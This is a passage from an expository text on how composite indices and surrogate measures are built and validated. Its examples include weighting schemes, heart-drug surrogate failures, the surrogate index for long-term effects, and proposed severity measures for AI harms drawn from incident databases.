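If the effective weights differ from the intended ones, a designer can try to calculate nominal weights that would correct this. Paruolo and colleagues derive a formula that assumes linear relationships. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for standardised indicators, which multiplies the inverse of the correlation matrix by the square roots of the intended contributions. For the dean's index, this formula gives weights of 0.46 for publications and 0.27 each for teaching and administration, which make all three correlate equally with the index.

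The method fails when a designer wants strongly correlated indicators to have very different influence. Suppose two standardised indicators correlate at 0.7, and the designer wants the second to have a quarter of the first's influence. Even with a weight of zero, the second indicator shares 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the index's variation, because the index is then simply the first indicator. Reducing its influence to a quarter of the first's requires a negative weight, and the formula gives weights of 1.44 and −0.44. The index would then fall whenever the second indicator improved and the first stayed the same.

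Paruolo and colleagues tried the calculation on all six of their indices except the 2010 Human Development Index, and four of the five needed negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where the two components that should have counted equally needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41. Beauducel and Kock argue that if designers have good reasons for their weights, it is hard to justify letting correlations distort them. That is a good reason to check for distortion, but correcting it with a negative weight on education would lower a country's score when its schools improved, which would be harder to justify than the distortion.

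*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) offers three tools for examining the problem. The first estimates the uncertainty of each correlation ratio. The second separates an indicator's own influence from the influence it has through correlation. It predicts the indicator from all the others, then measures how much of the index's variation the unpredicted part explains. If that part explains very little, changing the indicator's weight will probably have little effect. The third tool searches by computer for weights that bring the correlation ratios as close as possible to their targets, including where the relationships are curved.

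Becker and colleagues applied the tools to the Resource Governance Index, which rated how openly 58 countries managed their oil, gas and mining. Reporting practices had a weight of 40 per cent and the other three components 20 per cent each, but their actual shares of influence on the index were 30 per cent for reporting and 28, 21 and 21 per cent for the rest. Making the influence match the stated weights exactly required a weight of −0.46 on safeguards and quality controls. When only positive weights were allowed, the search put almost all the weight on reporting practices, but their share of the influence still reached only 37 per cent.

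Reweighting worked much better for the Water Retention Index, which covers 4,789 European river catchments and has only weakly correlated indicators. The search gave all five indicators equal influence by cutting the weight on slope from 0.20 to 0.10 and adjusting the others. Becker and colleagues recommend using such results to understand an index and advise against adopting the new weights blindly.

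### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst score

The designer must also choose a rule for combining the indicators. The rule determines the index's *compensability*, which is how much a good score on one indicator can offset a bad score on another. Suppose three more members join the running club, and the club weights the pulse, the run and the stairs equally.

| Member | Scores | Mean (adding) | Geometric mean (multiplying) | Worst score |
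|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Dev | 9, 6, 1 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Eve | 7, 7, 4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Each rule puts the members in a different order. Dev beats Cleo when the club adds the scores, loses to her when it multiplies them, and comes far behind both other members when only the worst score counts.

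When scores are added, a gain on one indicator can make up for an equal loss on any other. An extra point on any indicator raises Dev's mean by a third of a point, whatever the starting score. When scores are multiplied, a zero on any indicator makes the result zero, and a gain on a low score raises the result more than the same gain on a high one. If Dev improves his 1 to a 2, his geometric mean rises by almost a whole point, but if he improves his 9 to a 10, it rises by only 0.14. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that multiplication therefore gives countries more reason to work on their weakest areas. The United Nations switched from adding to multiplying for the 2010 Human Development Index to make its components less interchangeable. Paruolo and colleagues found that the three components would have been equally balanced in influence under either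 rule.

The worst-score rule allows no compensation between indicators. It suits a test of drinking water, where a low nitrate level cannot make up for a dangerous amount of arsenic. But only an improvement in the weakest indicator can raise the overall score, which is also sensitive to random error. If a member's three true scores are all 5 and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest reading will average about 4.2. Adding more indicators with true scores of 5 would lower that average further.

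Some other methods limit compensation without discarding so much. They compare countries on each indicator, ignoring the size of the differences, and then look for the overall ranking that best fits these comparisons. According to the OECD, weights can express importance in such a method because they no longer act as exchange rates between indicators. However, a country gets no credit for being far ahead, and the number of possible rankings grows very quickly as countries are added.

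### Multiplying ranked categories

Multiplying scores causes a particular problem when they represent ranked categories, as they do in England's biodiversity metric. If two sites have equal area, one with a high-ranking habitat type in poor condition scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one with a medium-ranking type in moderate condition scores higher, at 4 × 2 = 8.

If the type scores for low, medium, high and very high change from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 1, 3, 9 and 27, the order of the types stays the same, but the first site now scores higher, with 9 × 1 = 9 against 3 × 2 = 6 for the second. With the alternative scores that Marshall and colleagues suggested for type and condition, the sites tie at 8.

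If we know only that a high type outranks a medium one, these sets of numbers are equally good, and the data can't show which site is better. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, acknowledge that the scores people attach to categories are to some extent arbitrary. Doubling all the type scores would not matter, because it would double every site's total. When scores are multiplied, the comparison between sites depends on the ratios between the scores, so a designer needs evidence for those ratios, such as a criterion measure showing that one type is worth three times as much as another. Adding the scores would not avoid the problem, since the result would depend on the gaps between them. Without such evidence, a designer can safely compare two sites only when one is at least as good as the other on both scales.

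### Where weights come from

The simplest choice is to weight every indicator equally, which is easy to explain and avoids an argument when nobody has good grounds for other weights. The result still depends on which indicators the designer includes and how they are grouped, although designers often defend equal weighting as neutral. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index of 166 equally weighted indicators. The environment has 34 per cent of the nominal weight because the researchers had 57 indicators for it. Including two indicators that measure nearly the same thing also counts it twice. The OECD gives the example of the percentage of firms that use the internet and the percentage that have a website, which correlated 0.88 in 2003. Whether these are duplicates or separate aspects of technology use depends on how the construct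 is defined, and cannot be determined from the correlation.

Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. The most common in economics is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination with the largest possible variance, given a limit on the overall size of the weights. But a combination with large variance need not be a good measure. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026), an economics discussion paper, considers two indicators of a construct with a variance of 1. The first indicator has random error with a variance of 0.5, and the second has error with a variance of 4. Principal component analysis gives the first a weight of 0.26 and the second a weight of 0.97, while the best linear prediction of the construct would use 0.62 and 0.08. Standardising the indicators first reduces the problem but still gives the noisier one too much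 weight.

Another statistical method, benefit of the doubt, gives each country the weights most favorable to it. No government can then complain that the weights are unfair to it, but many countries may tie at the top, and countries with different weights are hard to compare. If a designer has a criterion measure, regression can find the weights that best predict it. The quality of those weights depends on the quality of the criterion and the sample. The ten runners the club sent to the laboratory would give very uncertain weights for three indicators.

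Experts can help set the weights by contributing knowledge that is missing from the data. In a common procedure, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators and the designer averages the results. The OECD recommends this procedure for no more than 10 to 12 indicators, because people become inconsistent with longer lists. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever needs political attention most urgently, even if something else matters more to the construct. The OECD advises choosing experts who know the whole subject, rather than, for example, having bird specialists set the weights for all biodiversity.

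For the broadest choices, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment, the OECD considers ordinary voters the relevant experts. Public preferences give the weights some democratic legitimacy, but *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* points out that the importance of each part of life varies from person to person, so an average may represent few people well. The wording of the survey question also matters. In an index that adds or multiplies, the weights are exchange rates, which answers to "How important is health?" do not measure. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, comes closer. People choose between whole scenarios, such as better health with a lower income, and researchers infer the exchange rates from their choices. Anyone who sets severity weights for AI harms will face the same problem.

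Some designers combine these approaches. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* uses the experts' disagreement to set a permitted range for each weight. An algorithm then picks the weights that separate the scores most clearly while staying within those ranges. The ranges prevent the algorithm from choosing weights the experts would reject, but a wide spread of scores is not evidence that the scores measure the construct.

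The OECD compared five methods of weighting the eight indicators in the Technology Achievement Index, and the choice of method changed both the weights and some countries' ranks. Technology exports had 6 per cent of the weight under factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis, and 21 per cent when experts compared the indicators in pairs. Among 23 countries, Finland came first under all five methods, but South Korea ranged from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to sixteenth.

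### Whether to combine the indicators at all

Nardo and colleagues quote the economist Andrew Sharpe, who divides the field into aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe a single figure can capture something real and attract attention from the press and policymakers. Non-aggregators would publish a good set of indicators without combining them, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. A single figure can also hide a serious failure in one area, making it harder to see what needs fixing. The economist Amartya Sen initially opposed composite indices but came to accept the Human Development Index because it put his ideas about human capabilities into practice.

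Those who oppose combining indicators into an index are right that statistics alone cannot supply the weights. But unless one option is better on every indicator, a decision-maker who has only the separate indicators must still weigh them somehow. An index at least puts in writing how much improvement on one indicator makes up for a decline on another.

As a compromise, a designer can publish the separate indicators alongside the index and show how far the ranking moves under other defensible weights. Finland would stay first, but Norway's rank would have to be reported with a wide range. The case for keeping the indicators separate is stronger when they have strong negative correlations, because the total then hides a conflict that a decision-maker ought to see. Becker and colleagues report that an earlier review of the Sustainable Society Index reached this conclusion and recommended a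 scoreboard.

### An index inside a regression

Researchers also use indices to adjust for something they cannot observe. Suppose the running club wants to know whether coaching improves members' marathon results after allowing for fitness. It would like to estimate

marathon result = α + β × fitness + γ × coaching + error

where β is the effect of fitness and γ the effect of coaching, each with the other held fixed. In place of fitness, the club uses the fitness score. Millimet and Paloyo show that, outside special cases, no weighted sum of indicators can guarantee consistent estimates of both β and γ. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

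Suppose, for example, that fitness and coaching each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because fitter members book more coaching. Suppose also that the true β is 1 and the true γ is 0, so coaching has no effect. If the fitness score equals true fitness plus independent random error with a variance of 1, a regression with unlimited data will estimate β as 0.43 and γ as 0.29. Coaching appears to help because it carries information about members' fitness that the score misses.

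The club could correct β by multiplying every fitness score by 0.43, but the estimate of γ would remain 0.29. The theorem generalises this result. To get the right β, the club would need the weights from a regression of true fitness on the indicators and coaching together, but it has no record of true fitness. Even those weights would give the wrong γ unless coaching did not help predict fitness once the indicators were known, or the errors in the index had a special form that exactly offset the problem. Millimet and Paloyo call the result a "(near) impossibility" because of these exceptions.

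The theorem does not determine how large the errors will be. If the random error in the club's score had a variance of one ninth, the false effect of coaching would shrink to about 0.06. But the club cannot tell whether the false effect is large or small without knowing how much error the score contains, and trying several sets of weights will not necessarily help it find out.

Millimet and Paloyo limit their argument to indices used as explanatory variables in a regression and explicitly exclude indices used for ranking, so the theorem does not show that a composite index is useless for describing a group or comparing its members. They also exclude cases where a law or convention defines the quantity by the formula itself, because there is then no separate true value from which the index could differ. A developer's legal duty to provide biodiversity units in England is close to this, but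 anyone who treats the units as a measure of wildlife is using them as a proxy again.

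## When does a proxy remain a valid indicator?

Doctors often cannot wait to find out whether a treatment keeps patients alive, so they judge it by something that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. They call this a *surrogate*, a proxy used to judge whether an intervention changed the outcome of interest. Medicine has tested its surrogates unusually hard, because researchers can run a randomised trial and count the deaths. People who call a surrogate valid may be making any of four claims. Take blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of a stroke:

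1. People with higher blood pressure have more strokes than people with lower blood pressure.
2. When one person's blood pressure rises, that person's risk rises too.
3. A drug that lowers blood pressure lowers the risk by as much as the fall in pressure would suggest.
4. All this remains true for other patients, in other countries and in twenty years' time.

### Differences between people and changes within them

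The first claim can be true when the second is false. Suppose a blood marker and a patient's health both depend on the patient's constitution, which never changes, and each also varies from year to year for reasons of its own:

marker = constitution + yearly variation in the marker

health = constitution + yearly variation in health

Suppose a health marker and a patient's actual health are each the sum of the patient's constitution, which stays fixed, and a separate yearly variation. Constitution has a variance of 9, each yearly variation has a variance of 1, and all are independent. Across patients in a single year, the marker and health correlate at 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. From one year to the next, constitution cancels out, so the change in the marker has no correlation with the change in health. A researcher who examined a thousand patients once would have excellent evidence that the marker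 tracks health across patients, but no evidence that a change in the marker indicates a change in health.

Internet companies face this problem when they use a week of clicks to predict whether people will still be visiting in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts expected such predictions to be biased, partly because people with more free time both click more now and stay longer. A redesign can attract extra clicks without giving people more free time, so the prediction may overstate how many will stay. The paper also cites a 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, that varied the number of adverts. Compared with the experiment's results, estimates from ordinary usage data were often biased despite elaborate statistical controls,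 and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and killed patients

After a heart attack, damaged muscle can produce extra beats that start before the heart has filled. In the usual account, quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, doctors worried because these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

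The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths after a heart attack. The researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. They gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped early, after an average of ten months, because too many patients on the drugs were dying. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the treated patients' risk of death from any cause as 2.5 times that of the placebo group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and their risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm as 3.6 times (1.7 to 7.9).

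The drugs suppressed the extra beats. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, they also caused fatal rhythm disturbances, and a follow-on trial of a third drug ended in 1992 because mortality was higher there too. Extra beats might still have identified the patients at greatest risk, as in the first claim, but they did not predict these drugs' effects, as the third claim requires.

A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how deaths can make a surrogate look better. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 on placebo. Among the patients whose hearts the team could still record at week six, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The team concluded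 that lorcainide was an effective treatment for arrhythmia, adding that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

But patients who had died had no recording at week six, so these figures leave them out. If we count every death as a severe rhythm disturbance, the figures become 11 of 33 (33 per cent) on lorcainide and 14 of 35 (40 per cent) on placebo, and most of the apparent benefit disappears. Even this comparison is uncertain, because another 27 patients had no recording at week six for other reasons.

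Evidence of harm in one group of patients does not necessarily apply to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the larger trial's result too readily to people with other heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* goes further and says that the extra mortality does not apply to patients whose rhythm disturbance starts above the ventricles. It cites a comparison of 236 such patients with 154 at a research clinic, which found no significant difference in six-year survival. A comparison this small, and without randomisation, could easily miss a moderate difference.

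### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate would have to do to replace the true outcome in a trial. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his definition, which requires that a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. His main criterion for achieving this is that, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

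P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

where the vertical bar means "given". Statisticians also write this as Y ⊥ T | S and say that the outcome is independent of treatment, given the surrogate.

To see why this works, we can split the probability of an outcome under a treatment according to the value of the surrogate:

P(Y | T) = sum over all values s of P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | T)

Treatment appears only in the last term, so a treatment that does not change the surrogate's distribution cannot change the outcome's distribution. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. Otherwise, it would meet the criterion trivially whenever the treatment had no effect.

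The heart drugs did not meet this condition. If the risk of death had depended only on the number of extra beats, and fewer extra beats had meant a lower risk, suppressing them would have reduced deaths. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* points out that a marker may satisfy Prentice's criteria for one intervention and fail them for others. For example, evidence that extra beats are a valid surrogate for the risk of death in trials of exercise would not have shown that they are valid in trials of flecainide.

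Later researchers respect the criterion more than they use it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking it requires a trial in which enough patients in both groups have reached the final outcome, and surrogates exist to avoid running such trials. Another is that a treatment can fail the criterion even when it works entirely through the surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example, which here becomes a job-training course. T is 1 for people who took the course and 0 for everyone else, and U is ability, which nobody measures:

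early earnings S = T + U

later earnings Y = S + U

The course raises later earnings by exactly 1, entirely by raising early earnings. If a trained and an untrained person have the same early earnings, the trained person must have one unit less ability, because the course raised their early earnings, and will earn one unit less later. The criterion fails because ability affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Among untrained people, later earnings are always twice early earnings, so an analyst who relied on their data would predict that the course adds 2 to later earnings, double the true effect.

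### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can also give the wrong sign. Let the benefit to a patient be

benefit = 0.5 × S − D

where S is the surrogate and D is a side effect that nobody measures. A treatment raises S by 2 and D by 1.5. The predicted and true effects are then

predicted: 0.5 × 2 = +1.0

true: 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5

The treatment improves the surrogate, and a higher surrogate is good for patients, yet the treatment harms them. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. It happens here whenever the side effect grows by more than half as much as the surrogate. If no untreated patient has the side effect, the surrogate and benefit correlate perfectly among them, so studying them more carefully would not reveal the harm. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states more generally that neither a strong correlation nor a known causal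 effect of the surrogate on the outcome rules out the paradox.

The paradox can occur without any side effect if people respond differently. Suppose that all patients start with the same surrogate value. A treatment raises it by 3 points in 60 per cent of them, for whom each point is worth 0.1 units of benefit, and lowers it by 1 point in the other 40 per cent, for whom each point is worth 2 units. On average, the surrogate rises by 1.4 points and an extra point is worth 0.86 units, so the treatment looks beneficial. Its actual average effect is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.62 units.

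*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, not just its average. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The uneven treatment breaks the second condition because it leaves 40 per cent of patients below where they started. Side effect D breaks the third condition, which researchers can check only if they have measured the outcome itself.

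Most of the platform experts told Sigerson and colleagues that effects rarely reverse sign in their own experiments. Researchers at Microsoft looked for a significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The exceptions tend to involve particular kinds of change, including changes to content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that demote clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts' confidence is also based on a selective record, since companies tend to end experiments early when the first results are very good or very bad, and they run few for years.

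### Combining short-term outcomes into a surrogate index

Several surrogates together may miss less of a treatment's effect than one alone. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term outcomes by how well they jointly predict the long-term one. It uses data from an experiment that has only short-term results so far, along with ordinary records that include the same short-term outcomes and the long-term outcome but don't show who received the treatment.

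Researchers first use the ordinary records to build a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment, which gives each person a predicted long-term outcome, the *surrogate index*. Finally, they subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

For example, a charity might give money to parents and want to know how this affects their children's chances of finishing school ten years later. Suppose that in the ordinary records, graduation rates are 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of enrolment at age ten, and 8 points higher for each standard deviation of test scores. If the money raises enrolment by 5 points and test scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 8 × 0.25 = 4 points. The index is a weighted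 sum, like other composite indices, but its weights come from a regression on the long-term outcome. The theorem of Millimet and Paloyo does not apply to it because it stands in for an outcome, not an explanatory variable.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing except measured background characteristics makes the treated and untreated groups different to begin with. A properly randomised experiment guarantees this.
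- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's criterion holds for the short-term outcomes taken together, given people's background characteristics.
- *Comparability*: people with the same background and the same short-term outcomes have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications in data of this kind, because the treatment and the long-term outcome never appear in the same records. To test the method, they needed an experiment whose long-term result was already known. They used one from the late 1980s, in which researchers randomly assigned people on welfare in Riverside, California, to a job assistance programme. The treated group had 4,405 people and the control group had 1,040, and records covered both groups for nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised the employment rate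 by an average of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from data on 13,725 people at three other California sites. They then compared the index with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (standard error) |
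|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 (0.9) |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the simple method gave almost twice the true effect because the programme's benefits later faded. The simple method's good result after one quarter was a coincidence, since the effect was still growing. The index did similarly well for earnings. After six quarters, it predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, and the true gain was $249.

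The team could also use the data they had set aside to test the assumptions. Surrogacy passed at six quarters, because the programme made a further difference of only 0.4 points among people with similar early records (t = 0.5). Comparability failed, because employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early records (t = −3.0). This failure biases the estimate only if the gap varies with the early outcomes. A gap that is the same for everyone lowers employment equally in the treated and control groups, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other.

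The result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme, and the researchers learned that six quarters were enough by comparing the index with long-term results they already had. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers could use one to evaluate a new programme of a familiar type.

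### How the index has performed elsewhere

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise on nine trials in poorer countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The trials measured outcomes five to twenty years later. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method they used to build it. They attribute this partly to missing surrogates. Indexes that predicted the long-term outcome more accurately in the ordinary records were not reliably less biased, so an index that fits those records well still needs to be checked against a trial.

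Bernard and colleagues' suggestion to read the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect fits their nine trials but would be unsafe as a general rule. According to *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), the index tends to exaggerate effects when good early results attract further investment. If a company gives more attention to customers who spend heavily in their first month, the results of that attention will look like results of the early spending. The index will then overstate the effect of a new treatment that raises early spending without attracting the same attention. Hidden common causes, like ability in the training example, can also distort the index. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for them using indirect measures such as test scores from before the training. Their method came close to the experimental results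 for Job Corps, a US training programme, where the standard index was biased. It still requires that the treatment work only through the surrogates.

Companies can check proxies against more experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that 14 days of Netflix data led to the same conclusions as 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. Agreement this high is easier to reach because most changes to a website have no clear effect. When the 14-day index supported launching a change, the 63-day results did too in 79 per cent of cases, and the index identified 65 per cent of the changes worth launching. These figures imply that at most about one change in ten was worth launching, so a manager who never launched anything would have been right at least 90 per cent of the time.

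The violation of an assumption may also be too small to detect but large enough to matter. Chen studied an e-mail marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, in which an index of early signals stood in for purchases. The index had a bias of 25 per cent, and its nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7 per cent of the time. A statistical check designed to reveal the problem did so in only 11 per cent of random splits of the data. Chen therefore recommends not treating a passed check as a guarantee, and observing the final outcome for a random subset of people to correct the predictions for everyone else. The experts in Sigerson's workshop similarly concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. They also warned that an index tends to work only for the kind of change it was built on, so one built on changes to notifications could badly mislead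 a team changing a ranking algorithm.

### Conditions for validity and how to refute them

Evidence from medicine, job training and online experiments suggests four conditions for a proxy to remain valid. Testers should decide beforehand how large a discrepancy would count as failure, and use enough cases to detect it.

| Condition | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| The proxy differs between cases as the construct does | Take the proxy and a criterion measure in many independent cases and compare them |
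| The proxy changes when the construct changes | Take both measurements at least twice in the same cases and compare the changes |
| The proxy captures the effect of the intervention | Run a controlled trial that measures both, and check whether treated and untreated cases with the same proxy value have the same outcome |
| The relation holds in new places, populations and times | Predict the criterion measure in a new setting before taking it there |

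The field studies of England's biodiversity metric test the first condition. They found modest support for it in plants and no clear relation for birds, butterflies or ground invertebrates. None tests the second condition. Marshall and colleagues had years of species records but scored the habitats only once. If they scored the same sites again, they could see whether species had increased where biodiversity units had. Many of those sites are well-protected reserves where little may change, so the test would also need land that someone is improving or neglecting.

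The third condition matters most for a law that regulates building, but the field studies did not test it. To test it, ecologists would survey habitat and species on development sites and on the land where developers create replacement habitat, before work starts and again several years later. They would do the same at similar sites with no development, because a wet spring or a national decline in insects affects developed and undeveloped sites alike. They would need about 85 independent sites to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between changes in units and changes in species.

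They would also need to look for the equivalent of the side effect D. New houses beside a surviving meadow bring cats, dogs and street lights, which might drive away birds without changing anything on the meadow's checklist. Newly created grassland might also pass every check for good condition years before the insects of an old meadow reach it. To test for both, they would compare the number of species in places with the same score: new meadows with old ones, and meadows beside houses with meadows elsewhere. If the numbers differ consistently, the units leave out part of the effect of development.

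The fourth condition is unresolved even within England, because Hawkins and Duffus both worked almost entirely in the south. Countries that have adapted the metric have different habitats and species, so they would need their own criterion measurements.

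## How could a proxy for an AI harm be built and tested?

One way to score AI harms is to start from public reports of things that have gone wrong. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses 816 expert annotations from the AIAAIC repository, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. Each annotation records a category of harm and a group that suffered it. To rank nine categories by severity, the paper's measure, AIH, starts from an order of severity and needs no severity scores, so researchers don't have to claim, for example, that an injury is exactly three times as bad as a financial loss.

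The order ranks the groups that suffered the harm. In the team's illustrative version, which runs from least to most severe, artists and other content creators come first of nine groups, users sixth, vulnerable groups seventh and the general public last. An artist losing a career to an image generator therefore counts as less severe than a misleading political advert reaching the public.

To calculate AIH for a category, the team goes through the groups from lowest to highest and plots a point for each. The horizontal position is the share of the category's annotations up to and including that group, and the vertical position is the group's rank divided by nine. AIH is the area under the line joining the points, which simplifies to

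AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51, just below harms to autonomy, at 0.53.

The formula for AIH gives an average rank on a different scale, although Vei and colleagues describe AIH as a measure of how far harm is concentrated at high severity. An average treats the nine ranks as equally spaced, the kind of assumption the team wanted to avoid. It also can't detect concentration, because a category with half its annotations at rank 1 and half at rank 9 scores 0.5, the same as a category with every annotation at rank 5.

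AIH also does not measure the total amount of harm. It uses only each group's share of the annotations, so a category could grow tenfold without changing its score. Ten incidents that all affected the general public would score 0.94, while a thousand that all affected vulnerable groups would score 0.72. An annotation also counts once whether the incident affected one person or a million.

The team tested whether the ranking of categories depended on their choices. Swapping neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times hardly changed the ranking, and deleting 80 per cent of the annotations at random left the top and bottom categories in place. But when they allowed any order of the groups, the score for political and economic harms could range from 0.13 to 0.86. These harms came first largely because the general public was at the top of the severity order. Random deletion is also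 an easy test to pass because it tends to preserve the mix of cases, so it doesn't show how the ranking would change if the database systematically missed one kind of harm.

### A second measure that reverses the ranking

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a database that rates severity more directly, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covered 1,498 incidents by June 2026. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

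The researchers combined the three sets of ratings by adapting a tool that economists use to study inequality. A Lorenz curve lines people up from poorest to richest and plots their cumulative share of all income. A *Lorenz zonoid* extends this to several quantities at once. Here severity levels 1 to 5 take the place of people, and the number of incidents at each level takes the place of income. For each of the 32 possible sets of levels, the researchers calculate the fraction of the levels in the set and the fractions of the direct, indirect and inferred ratings that fall within it. These points outline a solid shape, which grows as the incidents gather at fewer levels. Two indices summarise how concentrated the incidents are, and they rank the categories in nearly the same order.

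| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm | Concentration (relative distance-Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two measures rank these six in opposite orders. The concentration index depends on how unevenly the incidents are spread across the levels, but not on which levels they fall at. If every incident had the same rating in all three sets, one level would have five times the average count in each set and the other four would have none. The distance between the full level and any empty one would be √(5² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 8.66, and the index would be 8 × 8.66 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.462.

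Environmental harm is almost exactly at that value because nearly every incident has an environmental rating of 1. This can be inferred from its AIH, since a category with every rating at 1 on the six-level scale scores 0.25. The concentration index would have been the same if every incident had been an environmental catastrophe with a rating of 5.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, more cases or greater importance to society, but they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer examination. The high value for environmental harm is a poor reason to examine that category more closely, because it results from how rarely the database records serious environmental damage.

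### What incident databases miss

A better formula would not fix the gaps in the data. The MIT tracker classifies 567 incidents under malicious actors and only 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Malicious acts may be that much more common, but a fraud with a victim and a culprit also makes a better news story than a slight rise in everyone's electricity bill.

Some serious cases come to light only by chance. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how severe her distress was. Her parents learned of the conversations months after her death, when the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop. Without that search, nobody could have asked whether the chatbot caused harm, though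 her death does not establish that it did.

The databases also leave out information needed for a harm score. Vei and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database does not systematically record who suffered the harm. The OECD's incident monitor does, but it relies mainly on software that processes news articles, and it records the type of harm without grading its severity. A list of incidents also lacks a denominator, such as the number of users, so it can't show whether ten reports came from a service with a thousand users or one with a hundred million.

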